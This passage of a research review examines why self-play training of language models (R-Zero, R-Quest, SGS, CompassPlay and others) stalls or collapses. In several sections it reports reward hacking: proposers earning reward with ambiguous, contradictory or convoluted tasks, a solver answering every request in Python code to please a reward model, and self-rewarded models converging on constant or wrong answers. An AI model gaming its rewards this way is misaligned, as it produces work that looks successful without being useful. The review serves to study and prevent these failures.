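Either bracket counts as zero if it is negative. Suppose a new problem has a similarity of 0.9 to the closest earlier problem and an average similarity of 0.35 to the whole memory. The penalty is then 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, half of the largest reward that R-Diverse gives for suitable difficulty. The first term discourages near-copies. The second discourages the proposer from returning to areas it has already covered heavily, even if the new problem is not a near-copy of any single earlier one. R-Diverse also draws 30 per cent of the solver's training set from the memory to limit forgetting.

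With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds and reached an average of 52.59, compared with 49.07 for R-Zero after three. Part of that difference comes from the longer training, because R-Diverse was at 50.68 after three rounds. The larger model averaged 56.46, compared with R-Zero's 54.69. Scores on individual tests did not all improve. Between rounds three and five, for example, the larger model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 17.71 to 12.19.

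Removing the memory component lowered the smaller model's score by 2.97 points, and removing the code-based comparison lowered it by 2.09, which suggests that both illusions matter. But GPT-4o still judged 53 per cent of R-Diverse's problems in the last round to be duplicates, down from 59 per cent at the start.

### What should count as new?

*R-Diverse* treats a problem as new if its solution follows an unfamiliar procedure. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) defines novelty by topic. Its method, Prism, sorts about 12,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset into 128 fixed groups by the similarity of their text embeddings. An untrained model's problems fell into 89 of the groups, but R-Zero's fell into only 65. One group held 951 problems, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them were about when one polynomial is divisible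 by another.

Prism multiplies the proposer's difficulty reward by a bonus for neglected groups:

bonus factor = 1 + 5 × e^(−visits to this group ÷ average visits per group)

A problem of suitable difficulty receives six times its basic reward if its group is unvisited, about 2.8 times if the group has an average number of visits, and only slightly more than the basic reward if the group is very crowded. A problem of unsuitable difficulty receives no reward in any group.

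Prism's problems covered 107 groups, but accuracy rose only modestly. On MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, the solver scored 81.02 per cent, against R-Zero's 79.60. The gain also depended on the size of the bonus, and replacing the 5 in the formula with 1 or 8 gave scores below R-Zero's. As Mishra acknowledges, a fixed map cannot reward a kind of problem missing from the original collection, and Prism measures the variety of its problems with the same embeddings it uses for the reward.

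In 2026 Lee, Nam and colleagues proposed a definition of novelty that depends on the solver. Their method, *OCNR*, trains a detector on the solver's internal representations to recognise problems like those the solver has already studied. The proposer loses reward when the detector rates a new problem as too familiar. They report that this let models improve over many more rounds in mathematics and coding. The definition suits self-play because two problems with similar text may still require different things of a solver. However, a nonsensical problem can also look unfamiliar, so a novelty reward needs a separate check that the problem is valid.

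*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) promotes diversity without defining novelty in the reward. For each batch, the method blocks a new random 15 or 25 per cent of the proposer's vocabulary, except for a few tokens needed for formatting, so the proposer cannot settle on one stock phrasing.

They assess the problems' novelty in wording, meaning and amount of learnable structure. They measure the last with epiplexity, an estimate of how much a model can learn from a body of data. In their R-Zero runs, epiplexity and the estimated number of distinct question types stopped changing after the second round. Overlap in wording stayed flat throughout, as did the share of problems whose text embeddings were far from those of all earlier problems, so neither measure showed the stall.

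Removing 25 per cent of the vocabulary raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.4 to 43.8. The same setting lowered the 4-billion-parameter solver's average from 38.3 to 36.5, while removing 15 per cent raised it slightly, to 39.3. To test the problems outside the self-play loop, Dineen and colleagues took the final problem sets from the larger model, kept only the problems whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. It scored 41.3 with the problems from vocabulary dropout and 38.2 with those from R-Zero. This is good evidence that the more varied problems were better training material, at least when the model writing them was large enough to work well under the restriction.

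These experiments used different benchmarks, numbers of rounds and training settings, so their results cannot be used to rank the definitions. Even the size of R-Zero's decline varied between experiments. In Li and colleagues' runs, the 4-billion-parameter model lost nearly all its gains by round five, while in Dineen and colleagues' version it finished 8.2 points above the untrained model. One difference is that Dineen and colleagues trained the solver to match the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority vote.

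There is also a theoretical argument for remembering earlier tasks. *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?* (2026) represents tasks as points in a network and progress as movement away from the starting tasks. At some points the network looks the same in both directions, so if pass rates are equal everywhere, a proposer with information only about its immediate surroundings must be as likely to turn back as to go forward. A signal that marks which tasks are farther from the start distinguishes the two directions. Real proposers have more information, but the result shows how backtracking can occur without an opponent causing it.

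### Is recycling the same as cycling?

Li and colleagues call repetition across rounds "mode cycling", which suggests rock-paper-scissors. The comparison would hold only if training went roughly as follows. The solver masters one kind of problem, so the proposer earns less for it and moves to another. While the solver practises the second kind, it forgets the first. The first kind then becomes rewarding again, and the proposer goes back to it.

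The evidence fits a simpler process: the proposer settles on a few kinds of problem and stays there. Mishra's 951 problems in one group show concentration rather than rotation. Dineen and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Between the first and second rounds of R-Zero, the solver's average agreement on new problems rose from 0.50 to 0.86 in the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 in the larger. At the second-round averages, the proposer can earn at most 28 per cent of the maximum difficulty reward with the smaller model and 16 per cent with the larger. A proposer that was best-responding to the solver would have moved to harder problems, but this one did not.

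Forgetting is the other necessary part of a cycle, and Li and colleagues tested for it in R-Diverse. They took 200 problems from each round, obtained answers from GPT-4o, and gave every set to every version of the solver. On the first round's problems, accuracy rose from 47.5 per cent for the untrained model to 60.5 per cent for the final solver. Later solvers sometimes lost a point or two on older sets but never fell back to the starting level. However, R-Diverse replays old problems to prevent forgetting, so this result is weak evidence about R-Zero, where forgetting might still contribute to the decline.

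*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reproduced a "reward seesaw" first reported in Absolute Zero, in which reward shifts back and forth between the proposer and the solver. When this happens without any change in epiplexity, the paper treats it as a sign that the roles are gaming their rewards. But a shift in reward does not show that the tasks have returned to an earlier state. Results on cycles in zero-sum games also do not carry over directly, because the proposer and solver can both gain at once.

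### Testing for exploitability

Researchers trained a new opponent against a frozen KataGo. Few studies have done the same with a language model, and none of the self-play experiments described above did.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests for exploitability in Solly, a conventional game-playing network, not a language model, that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. The researchers froze Solly at several stages of training and trained a new opponent for each position at the table. Against a version with only 10,000 steps of training, the new opponents averaged a reward of about 1.0 per round, and they gained less and less against later versions. This suggests that Solly became harder to exploit, but the later opponents may instead have got stuck in training, as with some of KataGo's adversaries.

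The nearest equivalent for language models involves no self-play. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six existing models on matching pennies with unequal prizes, a game with the same structure as hide-and-seek. For each prompt, the test used half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to measure how well that action did. The opponent got 15.9 to 56.2 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff, so all six models were noticeably predictable. When the models could use a randomizer, the largest gain was 13.7 per cent.

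What counts as an exploit is less clear for a model that solves mathematics problems. Any solver fails if the problems are hard enough, and the self-play loop has no game value to compare that failure with. KataGo lost to a program that human amateurs could beat, which suggests a more useful target. An equivalent test in mathematics would be to freeze a solver, train a new proposer against it, and look for valid problems that the solver gets wrong but much weaker models get right.

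## Why do proposers drift towards degenerate tasks?

Training makes a proposer more likely to write the kinds of tasks that have earned it reward. In most systems that reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, which is a reasonable measure of difficulty as long as the task is sound. But a solver can also fail because a question is ambiguous, contradictory or needlessly convoluted, and such questions are easier to write than good hard ones. A proposer can therefore earn reward without helping the solver, either by repeating old tasks or by writing new ones that are defective or pointless.

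### An ambiguous question can earn the top reward

R-Zero's reward can favor an ambiguous question over a sound one. The question "Two sides of a right triangle are 3 and 4. How long is the third side?" has two possible answers, 5 if 3 and 4 are the two shorter sides and √7 (about 2.65) if 4 is the longest. If the solver answers ten times and gives each answer five times, the proposer gets a reward of 1, because the reward is highest for an even split. A sound question that the solver gets right eight times out of ten earns only 1 − 2 × |0.8 − ½| = 0.4.

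The data gate in the published version of R-Zero has the same flaw. It accepts a question only if at most seven of ten answers match, so it admits the triangle question and discards the sound one. The solver then trains with either 5 or √7 as the answer key, depending on how the tie breaks. Because about half of the solver's new answers match the key, GRPO makes close to its largest possible update. That update trains the solver to favour one of the question's two valid readings without teaching it anything about triangles.

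Rewarding the proposer when the solver fails has a different weakness. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* that an invalid problem then gets the highest reward, because the solver never gets it right. Absolute Zero avoids this by giving no reward when every attempt fails, but an invalid problem is still rewarded if a single attempt matches the answer key by accident. The table shows the rewards from three formulas when the solver makes ten attempts. R-Zero takes its answer key from the vote, and the other two columns assume that the proposer supplies the key.

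| Question | R-Zero | 1 − pass rate | 1 − pass rate, but 0 if all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, solved 8 times in 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ambiguous, answers split evenly | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Easy, but the proposer's key is wrong and no attempt matches it | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Easy, but the proposer's key is wrong and one attempt matches it | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last two rows cannot occur in Absolute Zero, because Python generates the answer key. Systems without an interpreter need another check. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching for information, rewards the proposer when the solver fails. To screen out invalid questions, it first gives the solver the documents the proposer found and tests whether the solver can answer using them.

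### Invalid questions multiply over the rounds

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, measured this drift in R-Zero. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, sampled 200 of the proposer's questions from each round, and asked a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, whether each was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. It was 49.0 per cent in the tenth, but with samples of this size the partial recovery could be due to chance.

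Filtering lowered the share of valid questions. Only 27.64 per cent of the fifth-round questions that passed the data gate were valid. The two fifth-round figures imply that a valid question was about three-fifths as likely to pass as an invalid one. The gate rejects questions with widely scattered answers, as Huang and colleagues intended. But a flawed question, like the triangle question, may instead produce two or three competing answers and pass. The gate also rejects valid questions that the solver answers consistently.

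The same preference may explain why the share of invalid questions grows. As the solver improves, it gives the same answer every time to more of the valid questions within its range, and those questions stop earning reward. Its answers to invalid questions can stay inconsistent for longer, so invalid questions make up more of what still earns reward. This is an inference from the formula, and Li and colleagues did not test it separately.

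Ambiguity is not the most common flaw. Li and colleagues classified 1,317 invalid questions from the solver's training sets:

| Flaw | Share of invalid questions |
|---|---|
| Contradictory conditions | 28.9% |
| No solution | 27.5% |
| Ambiguity | 23.9% |
| Missing information | 13.7% |
| Poorly formed, or other | 6.0% |

A solver could refuse invalid questions, but R-Zero's training never rewards a refusal. Even when prompted to reject invalid questions, R-Zero's solver caught only 10 to 26 per cent of them, depending on the round.

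Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions harm training by building two sets of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. One also contained 507 invalid questions, and the other contained versions of those 507 that GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired while changing their difficulty as little as possible. The solver trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91 on seven mathematics benchmarks. The solver trained on the set with invalid questions averaged 46.54, barely above the untrained model's 46.17. Because a stronger model wrote the repairs, they may have improved the questions in other ways too, but the result is good evidence that invalid questions can cancel most of the benefit of valid ones.

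Wrong answer keys, as well as invalid questions, contributed to R-Zero's decline. By the tenth round, its solver's majority answer was correct on 2.06 per cent of the valid questions, so even a perfect filter for validity would have left almost no correct answer keys.

### Teaching the solver to refuse

The method that Li and colleagues propose, R-Quest, begins by training the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed. For this it uses 1,943 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol has labelled. A correct answer or a correct refusal earns 1, and refusing a valid question costs 0.5. Self-play then starts, and the proposer's reward depends on two sets of responses. In the first, nine responses check validity, and u is the share that refuse. If most accept the question, the solver answers it ten more times, and s is the share of answers that match the most common one:

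proposer's reward = ½ − u, if more than half of the nine responses refuse

proposer's reward = novelty × min(s, 1 − s), otherwise

Novelty is 0 if a frozen copy of the base model judges the question to be a variant of any of eight others from the same batch, and 1 otherwise. If seven of the nine responses refuse the triangle question, the proposer's reward is about −0.28. If only four refuse, the question is accepted, and an even split between the answers 5 and √7 earns 0.5, again the maximum. R-Quest therefore removes the reward only for flaws that the solver can recognise.

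As a result, the valid share of R-Quest's questions rose from 88.0 per cent in the first round to between 94.5 and 97.5 per cent from the fourth round on. After ten rounds, R-Quest's mathematics average was 51.92, while R-Zero's had fallen to 34.60, more than 11 points below the untrained model. A version of R-Quest without the validity check collapsed late in training, while one without the novelty check declined more gently and stayed above the untrained model.

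The validity figures call for some caution because GPT-5.6-Sol both labelled the solver's first training examples and graded the final questions, so R-Quest may partly have learned to match that model's judgements. The benchmark scores do not have this problem. The solver also became strict by the tenth round, when it rejected 86.36 per cent of the invalid questions in a held-out set of 297. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid questions) was 72.93 per cent, so it must have accepted only about 60 per cent of the valid ones. A proposer trained with such a check therefore loses reward on many valid questions too.

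The validity check also has to improve as the proposer improves. When Li and colleagues froze the validity judge at its initial level, the best mathematics average was 49.93, slightly lower than the 50.27 they got without a validity check. The frozen judge did help on coding and general reasoning.

### Rewards for open-ended requests

Outside mathematics, validity is harder to define. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to follow instructions, using one model as both proposer and solver. A reward model, a separate network that estimates how good a response is, scored the solver's replies. The proposer's reward was the negative of the solver's average score, so it was highest for the requests the solver handled worst, including any that nobody could fulfil.

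In some reported runs, self-play eventually degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". A penalty for moving far from the original model helped keep the proposer from producing meaningless strings. The solver also hacked its reward. With one reward model, it learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not code was useful. This shows that the proposer and the solver can both drift in the same run.

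The sample requests in Kuba and colleagues' paper become less realistic as training goes on. After 500 iterations, the request was to explain how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student projects. After 1,000, it was for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it was for a new programming language that combined Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. The solver's replies to the last two included a caveat that the task might be impossible, followed by a design. This is what one would expect from a reward for low scores, though three examples are too few to establish a trend.

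To fix this, Kuba and colleagues had the original model give each request and reply a second score, from 0 to 7, which they added to both roles' rewards. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. Only two of the seven criteria concern the request alone: whether the task is identifiable and whether the instruction is clear and specific, so a clear request for something impossible can meet both.

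The measured benefit was small. Each trained model's replies were compared with those of the original model, which would win about a third of the comparisons against itself because ties count separately. When self-play started from the original model, the trained model won 40.6 per cent of comparisons with the quality score and 40.1 per cent without it. A model that had already trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, won 40.9 per cent. Self-play starting from that model raised the figure to 43.1 per cent with the quality score and lowered it to 40.0 per cent without it.

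Tasks that use software tools are easier to check. In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes a user's request, a list of available tools, and the correct tool call. A program checks that the chosen tool is on the list, that the call includes every required argument, and that the argument values appear in the request. The difficulty reward is at its maximum for pass rates from 25 to 75 per cent and falls smoothly outside that range. It is zero if none of the solver's eight attempts matches the proposer's call. A task solved once in eight attempts gets 0.58 of the maximum, whereas Absolute Zero's formula would give it 0.875, close to that formula's maximum.

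These rules reduce the reward for writing tasks that the solver nearly always fails. But the program cannot check whether a well-formed call does what the user wanted, so Tool-R0 relies on the solver to rate each task from 1 to 5. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models sometimes hacked the reward by writing tasks that passed the automatic checks but were poor training material for the solver. They say this was rare, and less common with stronger base models, but give no count.

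### Valid tasks that teach little

An exact check can stop the proposer from earning rewards for invalid problems. Lai and colleagues tested this on integration, where the proposer supplies a function and its integral, and a program checks the pair by differentiating. The proposer earned a reward for difficulty only on confirmed pairs. In the first 50 training steps, the share of valid problems rose from 30.6 to 65.2 per cent, while the valid problems became slightly easier. The solver's pass rate on valid problems then fell from 42.0 to 17.6 per cent by step 200, so the proposer learned to write valid problems first and hard ones later. Over three rounds, the average valid integral also grew from about 24 symbols and operations to about 44. Lai and colleagues count this growth as progress, and their solver did keep improving, but in a much longer experiment similar growth was a symptom of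 drift.

That experiment is Self-Guided Self-Play, or SGS, which Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. It uses Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. All three roles began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in Lean proofs. A round has four steps:

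1. For each target theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer reads the target and writes a related theorem that should be easier.
2. The solver attempts eight proofs of every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. A third role, the guide, scores each new theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems with a pass rate of one half or less, and the proposer trains on the product of two rewards.

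The first of those rewards concerns difficulty. It is zero if the solver never proves the theorem, or if the pass rate is among the highest 30 per cent in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 − pass rate. The second comes from the guide:

guide reward = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions. The guide reward is never negative, and it is zero whenever complexity is 3 or 4. Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, which gives a difficulty reward of 0.75. If the theorem has a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions, the guide reward is 7 and the product of the two rewards is 5.25. An equally difficult theorem whose conclusion combines several unrelated alternatives gets a reward of zero. Training then rescales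 the products within each batch to lie between 0 and 1.

In Bailey and colleagues' setup, a theorem earns a reward only if Lean has accepted at least one proof of it, so the proposer gets nothing for an ambiguous or false statement. It still drifted when they removed the guide. The share of new theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent among the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the targets' length. A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any one part is, so a long list of alternatives can make a theorem awkward to prove without requiring any new mathematics. From one target about the sides of a triangle, the guided proposer produced a theorem that assumed an order for the side lengths, a case that a proof of the target needs, while the unguided proposer produced a convoluted set of alternatives.

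The unguided proposer also supplied far more theorems for the solver to train on, but the solver proved fewer targets than in the guided run.

### What each part of SGS contributed

Bailey and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions and with reinforcement learning on the targets alone. All five runs used the same method to train the solver.

| Run | Proposer sees an unproved target | Proposer trains | Guide | Result on the targets |
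|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best |
| No guide | Yes | Yes | No | Second |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Third |
| No conditioning on targets | No | Yes | No | No better than plain reinforcement learning |
| Plain reinforcement learning | No proposer | No proposer | No | Baseline |

The frozen and unconditioned runs also lacked the guide, so the no-guide run is the fair comparison for both. Showing the proposer an unproved target mattered most. Without one, the proposer still wrote many theorems that were difficult for the solver, but they did not help the solver prove the targets.

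Freezing the proposer prevents drift, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, also used a fixed model to write its practice problems. But the solver soon mastered most of what the frozen proposer could write, so the supply of useful theorems shrank and the procedure increasingly resembled plain reinforcement learning. Freezing the proposer in Tool-R0 also lowered the average score, from 47.84 to 41.65. In both systems, training the proposer worked better than freezing it, despite the risk of drift.

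### How much harm did the drift do?

SGS proved more targets than plain reinforcement learning throughout the run. After 6.3 million attempted proofs and new theorems, it had overtaken a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover given four attempts at each target. SGS also proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 targets that plain reinforcement learning never proved, though SGS ran for about twice as long.

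The guide accounts for well under half of that advantage. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of targets it would prove if training continued indefinitely. The estimate was 67.1 per cent with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it, a gap of about 53 theorems. When they refitted the main run's curve to random halves of its data, the estimate had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The gap of 1.6 points is larger, but if both estimates are equally uncertain, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Leaving out the last 30 per cent of the main run also lowered its estimate by 1.6 per cent. These figures don't include variation between training runs.

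The number of targets each run had actually proved is firmer evidence. It was higher with the guide at every point, even before the unguided proposer began to produce many convoluted theorems at about four million generations. The guide must therefore have helped in some way besides preventing that collapse, perhaps by favouring relevant theorems from the start.

It is also less surprising than it looks that the guided proposer avoided "or", because the guide was explicitly told to mark down "or" clauses. Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after a long trial run, in which they read the generated theorems and listed the faults they found. The experiment shows that a copy of the original model, trained briefly on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to get the format right, can apply such a rule for 200 rounds, but not that it would have noticed the fault itself.

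On this evidence, the tasks drifted dramatically but the solver was only mildly affected. The unguided run still did clearly better than plain reinforcement learning, whereas R-Zero's solver ended far below its starting point. One important difference is that Lean checks every proof the SGS solver trains on, so a useless theorem wastes computation but cannot teach a false proof. In R-Zero, an invalid question comes with an arbitrary answer that the solver learns to repeat.

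### When the solver leaves the proposer without a reward

Self-play can also stall because of the solver. Every reward based on pass rates requires tasks that the solver solves only some of the time. As the solver's entropy falls, its eight attempts at a theorem become nearly identical, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Pass rates then cluster at 0 and 1, where the proposer gets no reward, and it stops learning because it has so few rewarded examples.

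Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the SGS solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. Entropy fell quickly and the proposer failed to improve. With self-play, the estimated ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer.

The solver's usual training rule in SGS avoided this. It reinforces correct proofs only for theorems that the solver proves at most half the time, so the solver isn't trained further on theorems it already proves reliably. Entropy stayed stable and pass rates stayed spread out. The proposer also seems to help maintain entropy, because entropy declined under the same rule without a proposer, though more slowly than with CISPO. A steady supply of new theorems appears to keep the solver's attempts varied, which keeps the proposer's reward informative. Bailey and colleagues suspect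 that this link is central to successful self-play. They suggest that CISPO might work with an added reward for entropy or a penalty for drifting from the base model, but they tested neither.

R-Zero has the same dependence. In Dineen and colleagues' runs, the solver's answers increasingly agreed with each other, which removed most of the reward available to the proposer.

### Looking beyond the pass rate

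Two tasks with the same pass rate can differ greatly in what they teach, so some researchers have looked for a better signal. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the single solver with several that differ in size and in how randomly they sample, and rewards the proposer when the solvers' most common answers conflict. Solvers trained on the resulting questions gained an average of 1.34 points on competition mathematics. Using several solvers helps identify questions that merely suit one model's habits, but an ambiguous question can divide several solvers as easily as it divides one solver's samples.

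*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to estimate a task's training value directly. It computes the direction in which a correct solution to the new task would move the solver's parameters, and compares it with the direction given by solutions to reference problems. The closer the two directions, the larger the proposer's reward. In coding self-play with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the reference was a set of 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. Only the proposer's reward differed between the second and third rows below:

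| Proposer's reward | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| None (only the solver's objective) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Similarity to the reference direction | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The first row comes from a single run and the others from three each. Rewarding the proposer for difficulty helped with coding, but in mathematics it did no better than leaving the proposer untrained.

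The same idea failed at first on the 3,323 Lean theorems. The proposer wrote variations on a theorem the solver had already proved, and the reference was the solver's proof of the original, so the easiest way to match it was to copy the theorem. By the 75th round, 96 per cent of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, many differing only in their variable names. Under the plain difficulty reward, copies had fallen below 1 per cent by the 40th round. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how far the wording differs from the original suppressed the copying. *CompassPlay* then matched the number of targets proved in 150 rounds under the difficulty reward, using 40 per cent less computation.

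## What happens when the solver's own answers serve as the answer key?

Even a sound task needs a correct answer to grade the solver against. R-Zero has no outside checker, so it rewards the solver for matching its own most common answer. Training then makes the solver agree with itself more often. Accuracy tends to rise as well as long as the most common answer is usually right, but when it is usually wrong, the reward can keep rising while accuracy falls.

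### How agreement replaces correctness

Pu and colleagues tested an intrinsic reward based on agreement among the solver's own answers. The solver answers each task 16 times, and an answer shared by k of the 16 earns k/16. Suppose 12 answers give the same wrong number and the other four are right. Each wrong answer earns 0.75 and each right one 0.25, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +0.58 for the wrong answers and −1.73 for the right ones. Checking the answers with Python would reverse the signs of both advantages, so the intrinsic reward trains the solver toward the wrong answer.

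If all 16 answers are wrong in the same way, each earns the maximum reward of 16/16, and the group produces no gradient to correct the error. A correct answer that turned up later by chance would earn only 1/16, and training would make it less likely.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads under a majority vote like R-Zero's . Let p be the probability that the solver gives the most common answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the previous version of the model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is then

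new odds = old odds × e^(1/β), where odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60 per cent would rise to about 80, 92 and 97 per cent over three rounds. Each update in real training covers only part of that distance, but in the same direction. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. The derivation assumes that the most common answer to a problem never changes, which ignores any effect that training on other problems might have on it.

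With many problems, a model can earn the reward even more easily by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that such a model always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward without solving anything.

### Self-training on existing problems

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a model on existing problems without their answer keys. Because it has no proposer, it isolates the effect of a voted answer key.

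Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 17,398 mathematics problems of the DAPO dataset, with 32 answers per problem. At first, accuracy on three held-out competition tests rose about as fast as in training with the true answers. It peaked at about twice its starting level after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the self-assigned reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote a nearly random string of tokens followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

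Collapse can also take a less dramatic form, in which the model reasons correctly but gives a wrong final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In one, the model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derives the correct formula for a wheel's top speed and again answers 0. All the sampled answers to each question were 0, so they matched the majority and earned full reward. The model could evidently still do the reasoning, but training had stopped it from basing its final answer on that reasoning.

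He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same dataset with five intrinsic rewards and tuned four training settings for each. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority voting declined slowly, as did a reward for confident predictions at each token.
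- A reward for the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1.
- Two rewards for low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

The pattern is similar in programming. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared four confidence-based rewards and found that they helped early on, but that the risk of reinforcing wrong solutions then grew.

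Changing how the key is made can delay or prevent the collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues fixed the key to the untrained model's majority votes, training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy. A fixed key removes the incentive to give a constant answer, because giving it often no longer makes it the key. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also prevented the collapse for three passes through the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers across rephrased versions of each question, and its voting accuracy held steady on three Qwen models, while that of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. However, a constant answer would still match across both wordings, so rephrasing only makes the shortcut harder to find.

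### When agreement tracks correctness

He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases the model became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct.

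Training on wrong answers can still help with other problems. In a second experiment, a model trained on six problems for which the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong learned to solve two problems outside the training set. These were favourable test cases, because they were the same two that had gone from wrong to right when trained on directly. Still, the result shows that training on one problem can affect others, which the formula for a single problem leaves out.

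Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why a wrong answer key for one problem does little harm by itself. Each update combines gradients from many problems, and at normal batch sizes a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it. The harm depends on whether the errors from many wrong keys push the model in a common direction or cancel out.

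One experiment corrupted correct marks and compared the direction of the expected update with that of the true update. A score of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative score means they oppose each other.

| Source of the marks | Share of marks wrong | Agreement with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Errors that follow a rule about answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
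| Errors that follow the same rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

The value slightly above 1 comes from estimation error. Majority voting gave updates in the right direction on all five models tested, because its mistakes on different problems were largely unrelated.

Training on true answers still produced a better model than training on voted ones. After 20 steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answers on MATH-500 rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with voted keys and to 84.5 per cent with true ones. Errors also built up over successive steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail where a model has widely shared misconceptions or where training returns to the same problems until errors accumulate. Their runs were too short to reach the collapses that other groups saw after hundreds of steps.

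Small problem sets are a partial exception to the warning about repetition. He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more ended in reward hacking. Accuracy on other tests improved even with 32 problems chosen so that almost every initial majority answer was wrong. Shafayat et al. suggest that the model soon reaches agreement on each problem in a small set, so the gradient vanishes before the model learns to give a constant answer. Self-play lacks this protection because the proposer keeps supplying new problems. Proposers also tend to concentrate on a few kinds of problem, which makes the solver's errors more likely to push training in the same direction.

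How soon training collapses also depends on the starting model. In He and colleagues' runs, almost none of the rewards matched the true marks by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For a version of the Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, more than 80 per cent of the rewards matched throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with true answers.

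### R-Zero's answer keys get worse

Huang and colleagues measured how often R-Zero's voted keys were right. They first compared the keys for 200 questions from each of three rounds with GPT-4o's answers. A separate check used Gemini and included a fourth round. When one model both wrote and answered the questions, its keys were less accurate in every round. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence in answering its own questions.

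| Round | Keys correct (GPT-4o) | Keys correct (Gemini) | Keys correct, one model in both roles | Mathematics average, standard R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 63.4% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 46.6% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 32.6% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 33.8% | 46.5 |

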